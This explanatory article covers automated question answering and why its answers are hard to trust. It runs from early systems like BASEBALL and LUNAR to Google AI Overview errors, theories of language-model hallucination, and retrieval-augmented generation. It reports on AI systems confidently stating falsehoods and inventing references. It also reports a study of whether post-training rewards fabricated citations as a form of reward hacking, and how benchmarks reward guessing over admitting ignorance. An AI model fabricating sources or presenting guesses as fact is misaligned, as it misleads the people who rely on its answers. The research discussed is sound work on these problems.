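# Automated question answering with language models and the problem of trusting the answers

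## What automated question answering is and why trust is a problem

Automated question answering is the use of computer programs to answer questions that people ask in ordinary language. The most popular ones, chatbots such as ChatGPT and the tool that writes the summaries at the top of a Google results page, use a large language model. This is a program that has learned from a large amount of text which words tend to follow which, and it uses those probabilities to build an answer piece by piece. Most of the answers are right, but some are false, and readers can seldom tell which from the wording.

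Late in 2025 Stephen Punwasi, a data analyst in Toronto, noticed a news story about a possible lawsuit over the death of the wrestler Hulk Hogan. He had not realised that Hogan was dead, so he asked Google when it had happened. The AI Overview, the machine-written summary that Google has put above its search results since 2024, read, "There are no credible reports of Hulk Hogan being deceased." A Daily Mail headline directly beneath it mentioned the mystery surrounding his death. The episode appears in The Star's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, a reprint of a New York Times story. Punwasi was fairly lucky to have come from a news report and to see the contradiction on the same screen. Otherwise he would have had only a calm, grammatical answer and no knowledge of his own to check it against.

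### From databases to composed answers

Automated question answering is older than the web. In 1961, *Baseball*, by Green, Wolf and colleagues, described a program that answered questions about one season of American League games. It stored the month, day, place, teams and score of each game. The program read a question from punched cards, looked up the words in a dictionary, worked out the grammar and reduced the question to a list of attributes and values. "Where did the Red Sox play on July 7?" became Place = ?, Team = Red Sox, Month = July, Day = 7. The program then searched for stored games that matched every entry and printed the value it found for the attribute marked with a question mark.

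It printed the list too, so an asker could see how the program had interpreted the question before believing the result. Green and colleagues treated the asker as the final check. The program usually rejected questions it could not handle, but it might misread one without detecting the mistake, and then the asker could spot the error in the list or notice that the answer was unreasonable. If no game matched, the program printed NO DATA. But a yes/no question that matched nothing got a plain NO, so the printout was the same whether a game was missing from the data or had never been played. The Hogan answer is a little like this NO, because it also presents a failure to find something as a finding.

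A decade later, a system called LUNAR let geologists question a database of chemical analyses of the Apollo 11 moon rocks. A geologist could ask for the average concentration of aluminum in high-alkali rocks without knowing the database's codes for either. LUNAR turned each question into a small procedure and ran it on the data. *Semantics and Quantification in Natural Language Question Answering* (Woods, 1977), written by LUNAR's designer, reports that the system understood and answered 78% of the questions correctly at a 1971 demonstration. Clerical errors, such as faulty dictionary entries, caused 12% of the questions to fail, and problems with grammar or meaning caused the other 10% to fail. The conditions were favorable, since every question concerned something in the database and the organisers excluded comparatives, which LUNAR could not yet handle. The system never got a full test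 in working use.

Box scores and rock sample data suit a database because someone has already sorted the facts into fields. Most of what people want to know is written in prose, so the next generation of systems searched documents instead. By about 2001, these systems usually started by guessing the type of answer from the question, such as a person for "who" or a date for "when". They then searched a collection of documents for the question's keywords, picked out passages that contained a name or date of the right type, and ranked them by how many of the question's words appeared nearby. Asked for the national day of China, such a system would return 1 October. Large collections helped because a correct answer tends to appear on many pages in different wordings. IBM's Watson beat two champions of the quiz show Jeopardy! in 2011, and in 2017 Facebook's researchers described DrQA, which found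 relevant Wikipedia articles and extracted the answer from them.

The system can extract the wrong text, such as the national day of another country. But the words come from a document that a person wrote, and the reader can read the sentence around them.

A language model writes a new answer instead of returning an extract from a source. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (Sadeddine, Maxwell and colleagues, 2025) describes how people used to query a search engine, read one or more of the pages it listed and find the information themselves, whereas now they ask an assistant, which synthesises an answer from web sources. That answer may not appear in any document. It loses the source's own words, along with its hedges, its date and any sign that other sources disagree. For example, if a page gives a year as "around 1987, by most accounts", the assistant can state it simply as "1987".

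The Star reports a case in which someone asked Google what year the cellist Yo-Yo Ma entered the Classical Music Hall of Fame. The AI Overview linked to the organisation's website, which lists Ma among its 165 inductees, but its answer was that there was no record of his induction. A system that quoted the page might have chosen the wrong line, but it could hardly have produced this denial, because the page does not contain it.

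### Answering from memory and answering after a search

An answering system is the whole product that a person questions, including the language model and any search, filters and display around it. Today's systems work in two ways. In the simpler one, the model answers from memory, composing a reply from what it learned in training without consulting any documents. In the other, the system first searches for documents relevant to the question, a step called retrieval, and gives them to the model along with the question. An answer given after a search usually comes with links, while an answer from memory has no source that a reader could open.

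Many products do both, and the user may not choose or notice which. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, separated the two in a figure it announced in November 2026, which put ChatGPT's search queries at about a fifth of Google's. Southern (2026), in *Google's Search Volume Is About 5x ChatGPT's, OpenAI Says*, explains that the count includes each question that sends ChatGPT to the web. It excludes requests to define a term or give simple instructions, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *OpenAI称ChatGPT搜索量已达谷歌20%* (2026), which also notes that OpenAI did not give a source for its Google figure. Google handles more than 5 trillion searches a year, so if the comparison holds, ChatGPT handles roughly a trillion, not counting the questions it answers without a search.

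Automated question answering has a very large audience. ChatGPT had passed 1.2 billion weekly users by early December 2026, over 100 million of them paying, as DoNews reported in *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*. In *I/O 2026*, Google's chief executive, Pichai (2026), said in May that AI Overviews had more than 2.5 billion monthly users and that AI Mode, a conversational version of the search engine, had more than 1 billion. Google's separate chatbot app, Gemini, had reached 1 billion users by late October, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). These are the companies' own counts, and adding them up would mean little because they mix weekly with monthly users and many people must appear in several of them. The AI Overviews figure also differs from the others because it includes people who, like Punwasi, typed a query into a search engine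 and found a composed answer on top, without having decided to ask a machine.

### The trust problem

True and false answers look alike, and the person asking usually lacks the knowledge to tell them apart. Checking an answer uses up some of the time that the system saved.

When BASEBALL failed, the user could usually tell, because the program rejected the question, returned an odd list or responded with NO DATA. A language model generates false sentences by the same process as true ones, so fluency, detail and a confident tone are poor guides to whether a sentence is true.

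The asker's own judgement is also a weaker safeguard than it was in 1961. Green and colleagues could expect a person who asked about baseball to notice an absurd result. But when Google's AI Overview was asked when Bob Marley's home became a museum, it gave 1987, which would not strike an ordinary reader as odd. The museum opened on 11 May 1986, as Jamaica's Daily Gleaner reported the next day. Opening the three links would not have settled the date. The first led to a Facebook page, belonging to Marley's daughter, that had no opening date on it. The second was a travel blog with inexact information, and the third was a Wikipedia article that gave both years.

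Each AI Overview has a small-print instruction to double-check the answer. Checking is worthwhile when p × L is greater than c, where p is the chance that the answer is wrong, L is the loss from acting on a wrong answer, and c is the time and effort needed for a check that would catch the error. Readers can estimate c and L reasonably well, since they know whether the answer is for a pub quiz, where L is small, or a drug dose, where it is large. Estimating p is harder because it is the chance that this particular answer is wrong, and usually the best figure anyone has is an average over thousands of other questions.

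Oumi, an AI startup, tested AI Overviews and found them accurate about nine times in ten. At that rate, a reader who checks every answer finds about one error in every ten checks. At 99% accuracy, the reader would find one in every hundred. Because each check is less likely to find an error as the system improves, a sensible person checks less often, and the remaining errors are more likely to get through. Better systems still help because they make fewer errors, but accuracy alone doesn't solve the problem of trust.

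Newspapers and encyclopedias also contain mistakes, but readers cope, largely because they know something about the source. They learn over the years that one paper is careful and another is not, or that a fan site is good on discographies but unreliable on dates. A composed answer has the same style whether it draws on a court record or a Facebook post, and a system that is excellent on one subject may be bad at another without sounding any different.

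People's reliance on answers should therefore match how reliable the answers are, so that they accept those that deserve it and doubt or check the rest. Sadeddine and colleagues list overreliance first among the difficulties that language models pose for their users, since people may rely heavily on a false answer when making a decision. Underreliance, the rejection of a right answer, is also a failure, but it gets less attention because it leaves no embarrassing story behind. If ninety of a hundred answers are right, someone who accepts them all believes ten falsehoods, while someone who rejects them all avoids those ten but loses ninety right answers and has no reason to use the system. A warning label that makes readers equally suspicious of every answer moves them from overreliance towards underreliance.

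### Some basic terms

A hallucination is a plausible false statement that a language model presents as fact, such as the Hogan answer. The computer scientist Mary Shaw has called the current use of the word "appalling", because it treats software as a person and makes plain errors sound like quirks. The philosophers Hicks, Humphries and Slater prefer "bullshit", in Harry Frankfurt's sense of talk that is indifferent to the truth, and they apply it to a model's true statements as much as to its false ones. "Hallucination" is still the usual term in the research.

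Abstention means giving a response such as "I don't know" instead of an answer. BASEBALL's NO DATA was an early form. "There are no credible reports" makes a claim about the world that can be false, so it is not abstention, though a hurried reader might take it for a cautious reply.

An answer is grounded if the sources it cites support every claim in it. A grounded answer can still be wrong if its sources are mistaken, and a correct answer can cite sources that don't support it. Oumi found that about half of AI Overviews contained facts that their cited sources did not support. "Even when the answer is true, how can you know it is true?" Manos Koukoumidis, the company's chief executive, asked in The Star.

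Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and results. The standard example is a weather forecaster, who is well calibrated if it rains on about 80 of every 100 days for which she announces an 80% chance of rain. But a calibrated forecast isn't necessarily useful. If it rains on three days in ten where she works, she could announce 30% every morning and be calibrated, but this wouldn't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella. Likewise, an answering system that is right nine times in ten could attach "90% sure" to every answer and be calibrated, but its readers would be no better at picking out the wrong answers. Confidence figures help only if they are calibrated and also higher for answers that are more likely to be right.

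Verification means testing an answer against evidence that does not come from the system that gave it. Asking a chatbot whether it is sure is therefore not verification, and neither is repeating the query. Google's system may generate a new response each time, and two identical searches seconds apart can return one accurate answer and one inaccurate one. Opening a linked page is a way to verify an answer because someone else wrote the page, although the system chose which pages to offer. Punwasi's evidence was one line below the answer. The evidence about the Marley museum was in a 1986 newspaper report, which was not among the three links.

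## How a language model answers from memory, and why it invents facts

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes a small experiment with DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that anyone can download. The four researchers asked it for the birthday of one of them, Adam Tauman Kalai, and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but Kalai's birthday is in the autumn.

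### One token at a time

Software first cuts the question into tokens, each of which may be a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. "DEEPSEEK", for example, becomes D, EEP, SEE and K. The software replaces each token with a number, and the model puts the whole sequence through a calculation using numerical settings it acquired in training, some 600 billion of them in DeepSeek-V3's case. The calculation estimates how likely each token in the model's vocabulary is to come next. The software picks one, adds it to the end of the text and repeats the calculation on the longer text until it picks a special token that ends the answer.

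Whatever the model has retained from its training text is spread across those settings, and it affects the output only by making some next tokens more probable than others. No step in this loop looks up a birthday.

For example, a model might be asked when Bob Marley's home became a museum and answer without a search. The probabilities below are invented.

| First token | Next token | Answer | Probability of the answer |
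|---|---|---|---|
| 198 (0.8) | 6 (0.5) | 1986 | 0.40 |
| 198 (0.8) | 7 (0.4) | 1987 | 0.32 |
| 198 (0.8) | 5 (0.1) | 1985 | 0.08 |
| 199 (0.1) | any digit (1.0) | a year in the 1990s | 0.10 |
| I (0.1) | don't know (1.0) | an abstention | 0.10 |

The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each calculated given the tokens before it. If the two tokens in "1986" have probabilities 0.8 and 0.5, the probability of the answer is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40.

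The software usually draws each token at random in proportion to its probability, which is why the same question can get different answers. If two people put this question to the imaginary model, there is a 16% chance that both read 1986, and a 26% chance that one reads 1986 and the other 1987. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely tokens. At zero, the software always takes the most likely token, and everybody reads 1986. The answer is then repeatable but not necessarily true, since everybody would read 1987 if the training text had leaned towards that year.

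The model can abstain only at the first token. Once it has drawn "198", the sensible continuations are all digits, so a date follows. Kalai and colleagues think hallucination comes from what the probabilities are trained to match. They put little blame on the model's habit of starting sentences it has no good way to finish, since people also produce one word at a time.

### Why true training text still leads to false answers

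Training has two main stages. In pretraining, an algorithm goes through an enormous body of text and adjusts the model's settings to give a higher probability to the token that actually came next. The resulting base model continues text plausibly but does not yet work well as an assistant. Post-training makes it a better assistant, for instance by having people compare answers and adjusting the model towards those they prefer.

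False statements in the training text are one source of false answers. Kalai and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech wanted to show that a base model would make errors even if every sentence in its training text were true. This needs proof because a model could avoid errors by always outputting "I don't know" or by only reciting sentences from that text. But either model would be bad at the pretraining task, which is to match the probabilities of language in general.

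Their proof links generating true statements to an easier task, recognising them. They imagine a test, Is-It-Valid, in which half the items are true statements from the training distribution and the other half are errors picked at random from all the plausible errors. Any language model can take this test, because it gives every statement a probability. If |E| is the number of plausible errors, a statement counts as valid when the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, and as an error otherwise. The theorem is then:

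err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the share of the model's own output that is false, and err_iiv is the share of test items that it misclassifies. |V| is the number of valid statements, which is usually far smaller than |E|. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the difference between the total probability that the model assigns to statements above the threshold and those statements' share of the training distribution.

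The factor of two arises because errors make up only half of the test. A false statement above the threshold appears in the model's output with a probability of more than 1/|E|, but it makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the test. Each such mistake therefore counts at least twice as much in the output as in the test. The model can also err by placing true statements below the threshold. If it is calibrated, it gives the region below the threshold about as much probability as real text does. The true statements there are too few and too improbable to account for all of that probability, so the rest must go to falsehoods.

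If a person's birthday never appears in the training text, the model has no basis for favoring any date. Ignoring leap years, one date is true and 364 are false, and the model gives each a probability of 1/365. This is just under the threshold of 1/364, so the model classifies every date as false. Its only mistake is on the true date, which makes up half the test, so err_iiv is 1/2. The theorem then gives a minimum error rate of 2 × 1/2 − 1/364, or 99.7%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, also 99.7%.

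All this depends on δ being small, and Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining makes it so. If a model gave too much total probability to the statements above the threshold, scaling their probabilities down would lower the quantity that pretraining minimises, so training should already have made that adjustment. They also reprint OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which show good calibration after pretraining and worse calibration after reinforcement learning, a form of post-training that rewards high-scoring answers. The bound is therefore strong for base models but much weaker for the chatbots people use, because post-training can make δ large.

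### Facts that appear only once

A model that has seen enough words can spell a new one because spelling has patterns, but it can't work out a person's birthday from other people's, however many it has seen, because birthdays are arbitrary. Its error rate on such facts therefore depends on how often a question concerns one that was missing from the training text.

Alan Turing devised a way to estimate the chance that the next observation will be of a kind not seen before, and the statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953. Suppose a birdwatcher has recorded 1,000 birds, and 200 of them are the only one of their species on the list. The chance that the next bird belongs to an unlisted species is then about 200 in 1,000, or 20%. Kalai and Vempala applied this idea to facts in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), and the 2025 paper extended it to cover questions and abstentions.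 The 2025 paper's singleton rate is the number of facts that appear exactly once in training, divided by the number of training examples. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong.

A model can memorise every fact it has met, including those it has met only once, and still err at about the singleton rate. The supplementary proof in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a revised version of the paper published in Nature in April 2026, describes such a model. All its errors concern people whose birthdays it never saw, and the number of one-off facts only indicates how many such people there are. No other algorithm would do much better while staying calibrated, because the training text contains no information about those birthdays. The proof can treat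 them as if they were chosen at random after training.

The result assumes that people ask about each fact as often as it appears in training, which the researchers admit is unrealistic. The theorem also subtracts several corrections, including (35 + 6 ln N)/√N for N training examples. With a million examples this term is 0.12, so even for a perfectly calibrated model, a singleton rate of 20% guarantees a minimum error rate of only about 8%. With a hundred million examples, the guaranteed minimum rises to about 18%.

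Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the prediction in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, using models simple enough to control completely. They sampled 10,000 film facts from the IMDb database, each listing an actor, a co-star, a film, its director, its genre and its year, and built models that predict each item from the one before. They varied how often facts repeated, so that the share of facts that appeared only once ranged from 0% to 100%. As that share increased, the share of false output rose roughly linearly from about 0% to about 50%.

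Errors rose with the share of one-off facts, as predicted, but the slope was about half what the popular version of the result implies. On that line, 20% one-off facts go with about 10% errors. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the theorem subtracts miscalibration from the minimum error rate, and miscalibration also rose with the share of one-off facts. The popular rule that 20% one-off facts means at least 20% errors therefore holds only for well-calibrated models, and even these tiny models weren't well calibrated.

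Miao and Kearns found the same positive relationship when they fine-tuned transformers, the kind of model behind today's chatbots, on short biographies. They also found that repeating as little as 5% of the training data could cut hallucination by up to 40% without loss of accuracy. The repetition makes the model overconfident about things it has seen, which leaves less probability for inventions. Their article appeared in PNAS in February 2026. The journal lists its reviewers as A.K. of OpenAI and S.S.V. of Georgia Tech, which match the initials and affiliations of Kalai and Vempala, so this was not an independent test of the theory.

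### Errors that missing facts do not explain

The singleton account doesn't explain invented references well. Academics publicise their work, so a book or article tends to appear on a personal page, in a CV, on a publisher's site and in other people's bibliographies. Few titles should therefore be singletons, and errors should be rare, yet made-up references are among the most notorious hallucinations. Kalai and Vempala noted this difficulty in 2023. In the 2026 version, Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database would. That is plausible, but they don't test it.

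They class this as a problem of poor models, in which the information is available but the model represents it badly. Their simplest example is the trigram model of the 1980s and 1990s, which predicted each word from the two before it. It has to complete "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" the same way, because it uses only the words "out of". If the two sentences are equally common, it will choose wrongly between "her mind" and "his mind" at least half the time, however much text it is trained on.

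Modern models can also get a question wrong when no fact is missing. Asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials, although the correct answer is 1. The word is in the question, but the model receives it as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K rather than eight separate letters. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that writes out intermediate steps before it answers, spells the word letter by letter and counts correctly. Because the two models probably had similar training data, Kalai and colleagues take R1's success as a sign that V3 was a poor model for the task.

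They mention other causes more briefly. A question may differ from anything in the training text, and they suggest that some models get "What's heavier, a pound of feathers or a pound of lead?" wrong for this reason. The training text may also contain falsehoods, and base models repeat its misconceptions and conspiracy theories, although post-training removes some of them. Finally, some questions would take any computer too long to answer, such as a request to decrypt a well-encrypted message. "I don't know" would be a valid reply, but a calibrated base model will sometimes make something up.

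*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) gives better evidence that models can make mistakes about facts they can state correctly. The researchers paired scientists with similar careers, wrote a description that fitted both, and added one fact that ruled one of them out. For example, a physicist who "did not formulate the theory of special relativity" might be Enrico Fermi but cannot be Albert Einstein. Without web search, eight configurations of GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek models chose the wrong scientist in 2.5% to 37% of cases. The researchers also asked about the deciding facts separately, and many errors remained even where the model had answered those questions correctly.

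A companion test consisted of 500 questions about everyday choices, such as whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Many models recommend walking, even though the car has to be there to be washed. The Gemini model got 3.6% of the questions wrong, and the DeepSeek model got 36.4% wrong.

Hu and colleagues explain both results by frequency. Special relativity appears with Einstein's name so often, and short distances with walking so often, that the familiar association outweighs the detail that should decide the answer. They prove a theorem to this effect, but they assume that the details in the question don't shift the balance between the two candidate answers, which is most of what the theorem should show. Their experiments are more persuasive. If a model can reproduce a fact and still fail to use it, adding more facts to its training text will not remove every error.

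### Why errors survive post-training

A base model isn't specifically trained to admit ignorance, but post-training could teach it to. Developers have made progress on this, but when Kalai and colleagues asked ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek in November 2025 what PGGB stands for, they got three different wrong expansions, including "Perfect Guard Group Buy".

One explanation for why models invent facts is the way developers grade them. Most benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a scoring rule, give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else, including "I don't know". The expected score of a guess therefore equals its chance of being right, so even a random birthday, with a 1 in 365 chance, scores better on average than a blank. On a multiple-choice test of 100 questions with four options each, a model that knows 60 answers and leaves the rest blank scores 60, while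 one that guesses the other 40 scores 70 on average. The second model also gives about 30 false answers, which the score treats the same as blanks.

Kalai and colleagues checked how common such grading is in ten benchmarks from four prominent leaderboards. These included multiple-choice tests such as GPQA and MMLU-Pro, the programming benchmark SWE-bench and the very hard general test Humanity's Last Exam. Nine of the ten give no credit for "I don't know". The exception is WildBench, in which a language model marks replies to real users' requests on a scale of 1 to 10. Under its marking instructions, a reply that does not help the user should get 3 or 4, and a fair reply with some factual errors or hallucinations should get 5 or 6, so saying "I don't know" may score lower than making up an answer.

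The researchers picked a small sample of ten benchmarks for their influence, and other tests do reward abstention. HELM, the collection behind one of the four leaderboards, includes a bias test in which the right answer to many questions is that nobody can tell. The researchers know about such tests but argue that they matter little compared with the headline scores that companies advertise. Google's and OpenAI's reports on their models feature several of the nine.

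The 2026 version shows what the grading hides with results from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, such as which years Antonio López de Santa Anna was vice president. OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly, and left the rest unanswered. The later GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and declined to answer 63.2%. o4-mini scores higher on accuracy, although it gave nearly four times as many wrong answers.

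Kalai and colleagues also tested a simple safeguard in which a model answers every question twice and abstains if its answers disagree. With Google's Gemini 3 Pro, this cut wrong answers from about 28% to about 9% but lowered accuracy from 71% to 61%. The other three models showed the same pattern. A company that wanted the top place on an accuracy leaderboard would therefore leave the safeguard out. The researchers propose stating the penalty for errors in the question itself.

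It is harder to show that grading causes hallucination. The argument about scores is arithmetic, but it doesn't establish that developers' pursuit of higher scores has made their models guess. Neither version of the paper tests this by training a model under different grading rules. OpenAI's own summary of the research, *Why language models hallucinate*, states that evaluations encourage guessing but don't directly cause hallucinations.

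Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, comes closer to testing this. Naboulsi registered predictions in advance and put 900 questions about US case law, science and medicine to twelve openly available models, some only pretrained and others at later stages of training. Fabricated citations rose from 4.8% in base models to 56.7% after post-training. Asking for sources made post-trained models fabricate far more but did not have this effect on the original base models. Naboulsi also trained a program to score citations by their surface features, without checking whether they existed. It scored the post-trained models' output higher 86% of the time, mainly because that output contained more citations.

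This result is consistent with training that rewarded answers for seeming well sourced. But Naboulsi also predicted that fabrication would rise most where the incentive to fabricate was strongest, and it didn't, even after three more models were added. The cause may be more mundane: post-training teaches models to follow instructions, which makes them more likely to produce citations when asked, whether or not they have real ones. Naboulsi concludes "possibly, but not proven", and settling the question would take an experiment that changes the reward during training. The models were also much smaller than the leading commercial ones. Still, the result is some evidence against the hope that post-training, as developers usually do it, will steadily remove what pretraining put in.

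### Is hallucination inevitable?

Kalai and colleagues argue in their 2025 paper that language models don't have to hallucinate, though they are sometimes cited as having proved that models always will. They write, "Hallucinations are inevitable only for base models." They point out that anyone could build a system that never hallucinates from a database of questions and answers plus a calculator. It would give the chemical symbol for gold, work out 3 + 8 and reply "I don't know" to everything else. By their theorem such a system must be badly calibrated, but nobody needs it to be a faithful model of language.

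Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) argue the opposite case in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, using computability theory. They represent the truth as a function that assigns one correct output to every possible input. They define a model as hallucinating if, at every stage of its training, it gives an incorrect output for some input. They then apply diagonalisation, the technique Georg Cantor used to show that some infinite sets are larger than others.

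Suppose a table has a row for every model at every stage of its training, a column for every possible question, and each model's answer in the corresponding cell. The correct answers can be defined so that the answer to question 1 differs from model 1's answer, the answer to question 2 differs from model 2's, and so on. Every model in the table is then wrong at least once. If the correct answer to each question n instead differs from the answers of models 1 through n, every model is wrong about infinitely many questions. Better training data or a different design doesn't help, because the table already contains every stage of every model in the set.

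The proof is valid, but it has less to do with museum dates than its title suggests. Its "truth" is a function constructed so that every model in the table gets at least one answer wrong, and the argument doesn't show that facts about the world behave that way. The definition of hallucination matters even more. Each question has exactly one correct output, so "I don't know" counts as a hallucination whenever the correct output is something else. The database with a calculator therefore hallucinates constantly by Xu and colleagues' definition and never by Kalai and colleagues'. This difference accounts for much of the dispute. No model can answer every question correctly, and nobody in the debate claims otherwise. The diagonal argument doesn't address whether a model can avoid stating falsehoods.

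*Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) strengthens the theorem but limits its practical force. It allows a question to have several acceptable answers, and it proves that there is a single standard of acceptability by which every model fails on infinitely many inputs. But infinitely many inputs can still be a negligible share of those people use. For instance, there are infinitely many questions more than a million words long, but people don't ask questions of that length.

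Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, defend the stronger view and add an argument from undecidable problems. The standard example is the halting problem, which asks whether a given computer program will ever finish running. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can answer this correctly for all programs, so any model that tries must be wrong infinitely often. However, their theorem covers only models that have to answer yes or no. A model that can decline escapes it. (They also restate the theorem about infinitely many failures, but their printed proof does not work. It relies on k mod (k + 1) taking every value again and again, when it always equals k. The result rests on Xu and colleagues' proof.)

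*Incentives or Ontology?* (Ackermann and Emanuilov, 2025) challenges the OpenAI research more directly. It argues that hallucination comes from the transformer's architecture and that changing incentives cannot remove it. A transformer tracks which tokens go together but has no access to the things they refer to. It must always produce a next token, so it cannreally withhold an answer, and where it has little training text to draw on, it produces something that sounds right. On this view, describing the model as guessing is a mistake, because guessing implies that it could have done something else.

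The critics are right that words such as "guess" and "bluff" make the process sound more deliberate than it is. But "I don't know" is also a string of tokens, and training can make it more probable. Ackermann and Emanuilov accept that a model can learn to abstain as a pattern, but reply that it cannot tell when the pattern is appropriate. The SimpleQA figures suggest that it can, to some extent. GPT-5-mini was right 43% of the time when it gave an answer, against 21% for o4-mini, so it seems to have abstained more often on questions that it would have got wrong. This evidence is only suggestive, since the two models differ in other ways, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that models abstain indiscriminately. The critics also treat incentives as OpenAI's whole explanation, although half of the paper is about errors that arise in pretraining, before anyone has graded an answer.

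Their positive evidence is a "Licensing Oracle", an external program that checks each claim against a structured store of facts and makes the model abstain when the claim fails. They report that it blocked every false answer in their tests. This is good evidence that such a check can work where a store of facts exists, but it can't show that nothing else would. It also puts their position rather close to that of Kalai and colleagues, whose example of a system that never hallucinates was a database that replies "I don't know" when it has no answer stored.

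Such a system can answer few questions. Kalai and colleagues cite theoretical work finding that, for broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training text must either produce some invalid statements or fail to produce many valid ones. In practice, developers have to choose how many questions a model should decline, and so far declining has not eliminated errors. GPT-5-mini declined nearly two-thirds of SimpleQA's questions, and more than half of the answers it did give were wrong.

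## How systems search for documents and cite them

GPT-5-mini got 16% of SimpleQA's questions right from memory. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5-thinking, a stronger model from the same family, can get 95.1% right when it searches the web. Part of that gap comes from the stronger model, but search clearly helps a great deal on short factual questions like these.

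Systems that search before answering usually use retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) coined the name in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, where they joined a language model to a searchable copy of Wikipedia. When a fact changes, developers can replace a document instead of retraining the model, and readers get sources they can check. But RAG also adds several steps, and a mistake at any of them can end up in the answer.

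### Finding the passages

A system usually begins by turning the question into a search query. If someone has been chatting about Bob Marley's home and then types "When did it open?", the query needs the name that the question leaves out. Rewriting the question can also change its meaning. If a question about when the museum opened becomes "Bob Marley Museum founded", the search may return the year it was founded, which can differ from the year it opened.

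The system then looks for passages that match the query. The traditional way is to compare words, and the standard formula for this is BM25. It gives each passage a score by adding up the following quantity for every word in the query:

rarity × 2.2f / (f + 1.2 × (0.25 + 0.75 × length / average length))

Here f is the number of times the word occurs in the passage, and the other numbers are common default settings. Rarity is higher for words that few passages contain, so "Marley" counts for more than "home". Each repetition of a word adds less than the one before. In a passage of average length, ten occurrences of a word add only about twice as much to the score as one. BM25 fails when the passage and the query use different words. For example, a report that the singer's former residence had received its first visitors would answer the question but share almost no words with it.

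Vector search deals with this problem by comparing meanings. A neural network called an encoder converts each passage into a list of numbers, and a second encoder does the same for the query. The system then multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. This sum, called the dot product, tends to be larger when the texts are about the same thing. Lewis and colleagues split a December 2018 copy of Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words each, and their system fetched the five or ten with the largest dot products.

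Such a search treats "residence" and "home" as close, but it may also treat 1986 and 1987 as close, or two museums devoted to different musicians. Many systems therefore run both kinds of search and merge the results. Neither kind helps much if splitting the document into passages has separated a fact from its context. For example, a passage that begins "It opened the following year" is missing both the name and the date it depends on.

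Next the system ranks the candidates, often with a slower model that compares the question with each passage directly. A highly ranked passage seems relevant, but it may be wrong or not contain an answer. If the links are a fair guide to what Google's model received, the Marley search had already failed by this point, because none of the three linked pages settled the year and the newspaper report that would have settled it was missing. The model could then have given the right year only from memory or by luck.

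Social media sites rank high in these searches. The Star reports that Facebook was the second most common and Reddit the fourth among 5,380 sources that AI Overviews cited in Oumi's test. Some people also publish pages to change the answers.

### From passages to an answer

The system joins the chosen passages and the question into one text, which becomes the model's input. Space is limited and long inputs cost money, so the system may include only extracts. These can leave out a fact even when the search found the right page.

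This may be what happened in the Yo-Yo Ma search, where an extract from the long list of inductees could have stopped before Ma's name. Or the model may have received the whole list and still produced the denial. A user who sees the correct link under the false answer can't tell which happened. Google would need to know, because longer extracts would fix only the first fault.

The model still composes the answer one token at a time, but the retrieved passages now affect the probabilities, along with what the model retained from training. Lewis and colleagues tested their system on Natural Questions, a collection of questions that people had typed into Google. When none of the retrieved passages contained the right answer, the system still gave it 11.8% of the time, where a program that only extracts text would have scored zero. This improves accuracy, but readers can't use the retrieved passages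 to confirm those answers.

A model can draw on both documents and memory even while writing a single book title. In one of Lewis and colleagues' examples, a passage that mentioned *The Sun Also Rises* strongly influenced the model's choice of the word "Sun". After that word, no passage had much more influence than another. The researchers then gave "The Sun" to the same kind of model without any documents, and it completed the title from memory.

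A model can also misuse a passage that contains no error. One machine-written answer said the United States had had one Muslim president, Barack Hussein Obama. Its source was a book chapter titled "Barack Hussein Obama: America's First Muslim President?" Providing documents also does not prevent overconfidence. *CalibraRL* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave a small Llama model documents along with its questions, and many of the model's wrong answers still had a confidence above 80%, measured as the average probability of their tokens.

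### The original formula and repeated searches

Lewis and colleagues combined the search and the model in one formula:

p(y | x) ≈ Σ p(z | x) × p(y | x, z)

Here x is the question, y is an answer, and the sum runs over the retrieved passages, z. p(z | x) is the passage's weight, which the system calculates from the dot products, and p(y | x, z) is the probability that the model produces the answer given the question and that passage. A variant of the formula computes the sum separately for each token, so that one answer can draw on several passages. Lewis and colleagues trained the query encoder and the language model together to make correct answers more probable, without labelling which passage the system should have retrieved.

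Suppose a search on the Marley museum returns the three passages below. The numbers are invented. With the undated page, the model relies on what it learned in training, which slightly favours 1986.

| Passage | Weight | Probability of "1986" | Probability of "1987" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fan page with no date | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| Newspaper report from 1986 | 0.3 | 0.95 | 0.01 |
| Blog that gives 1987 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.90 |

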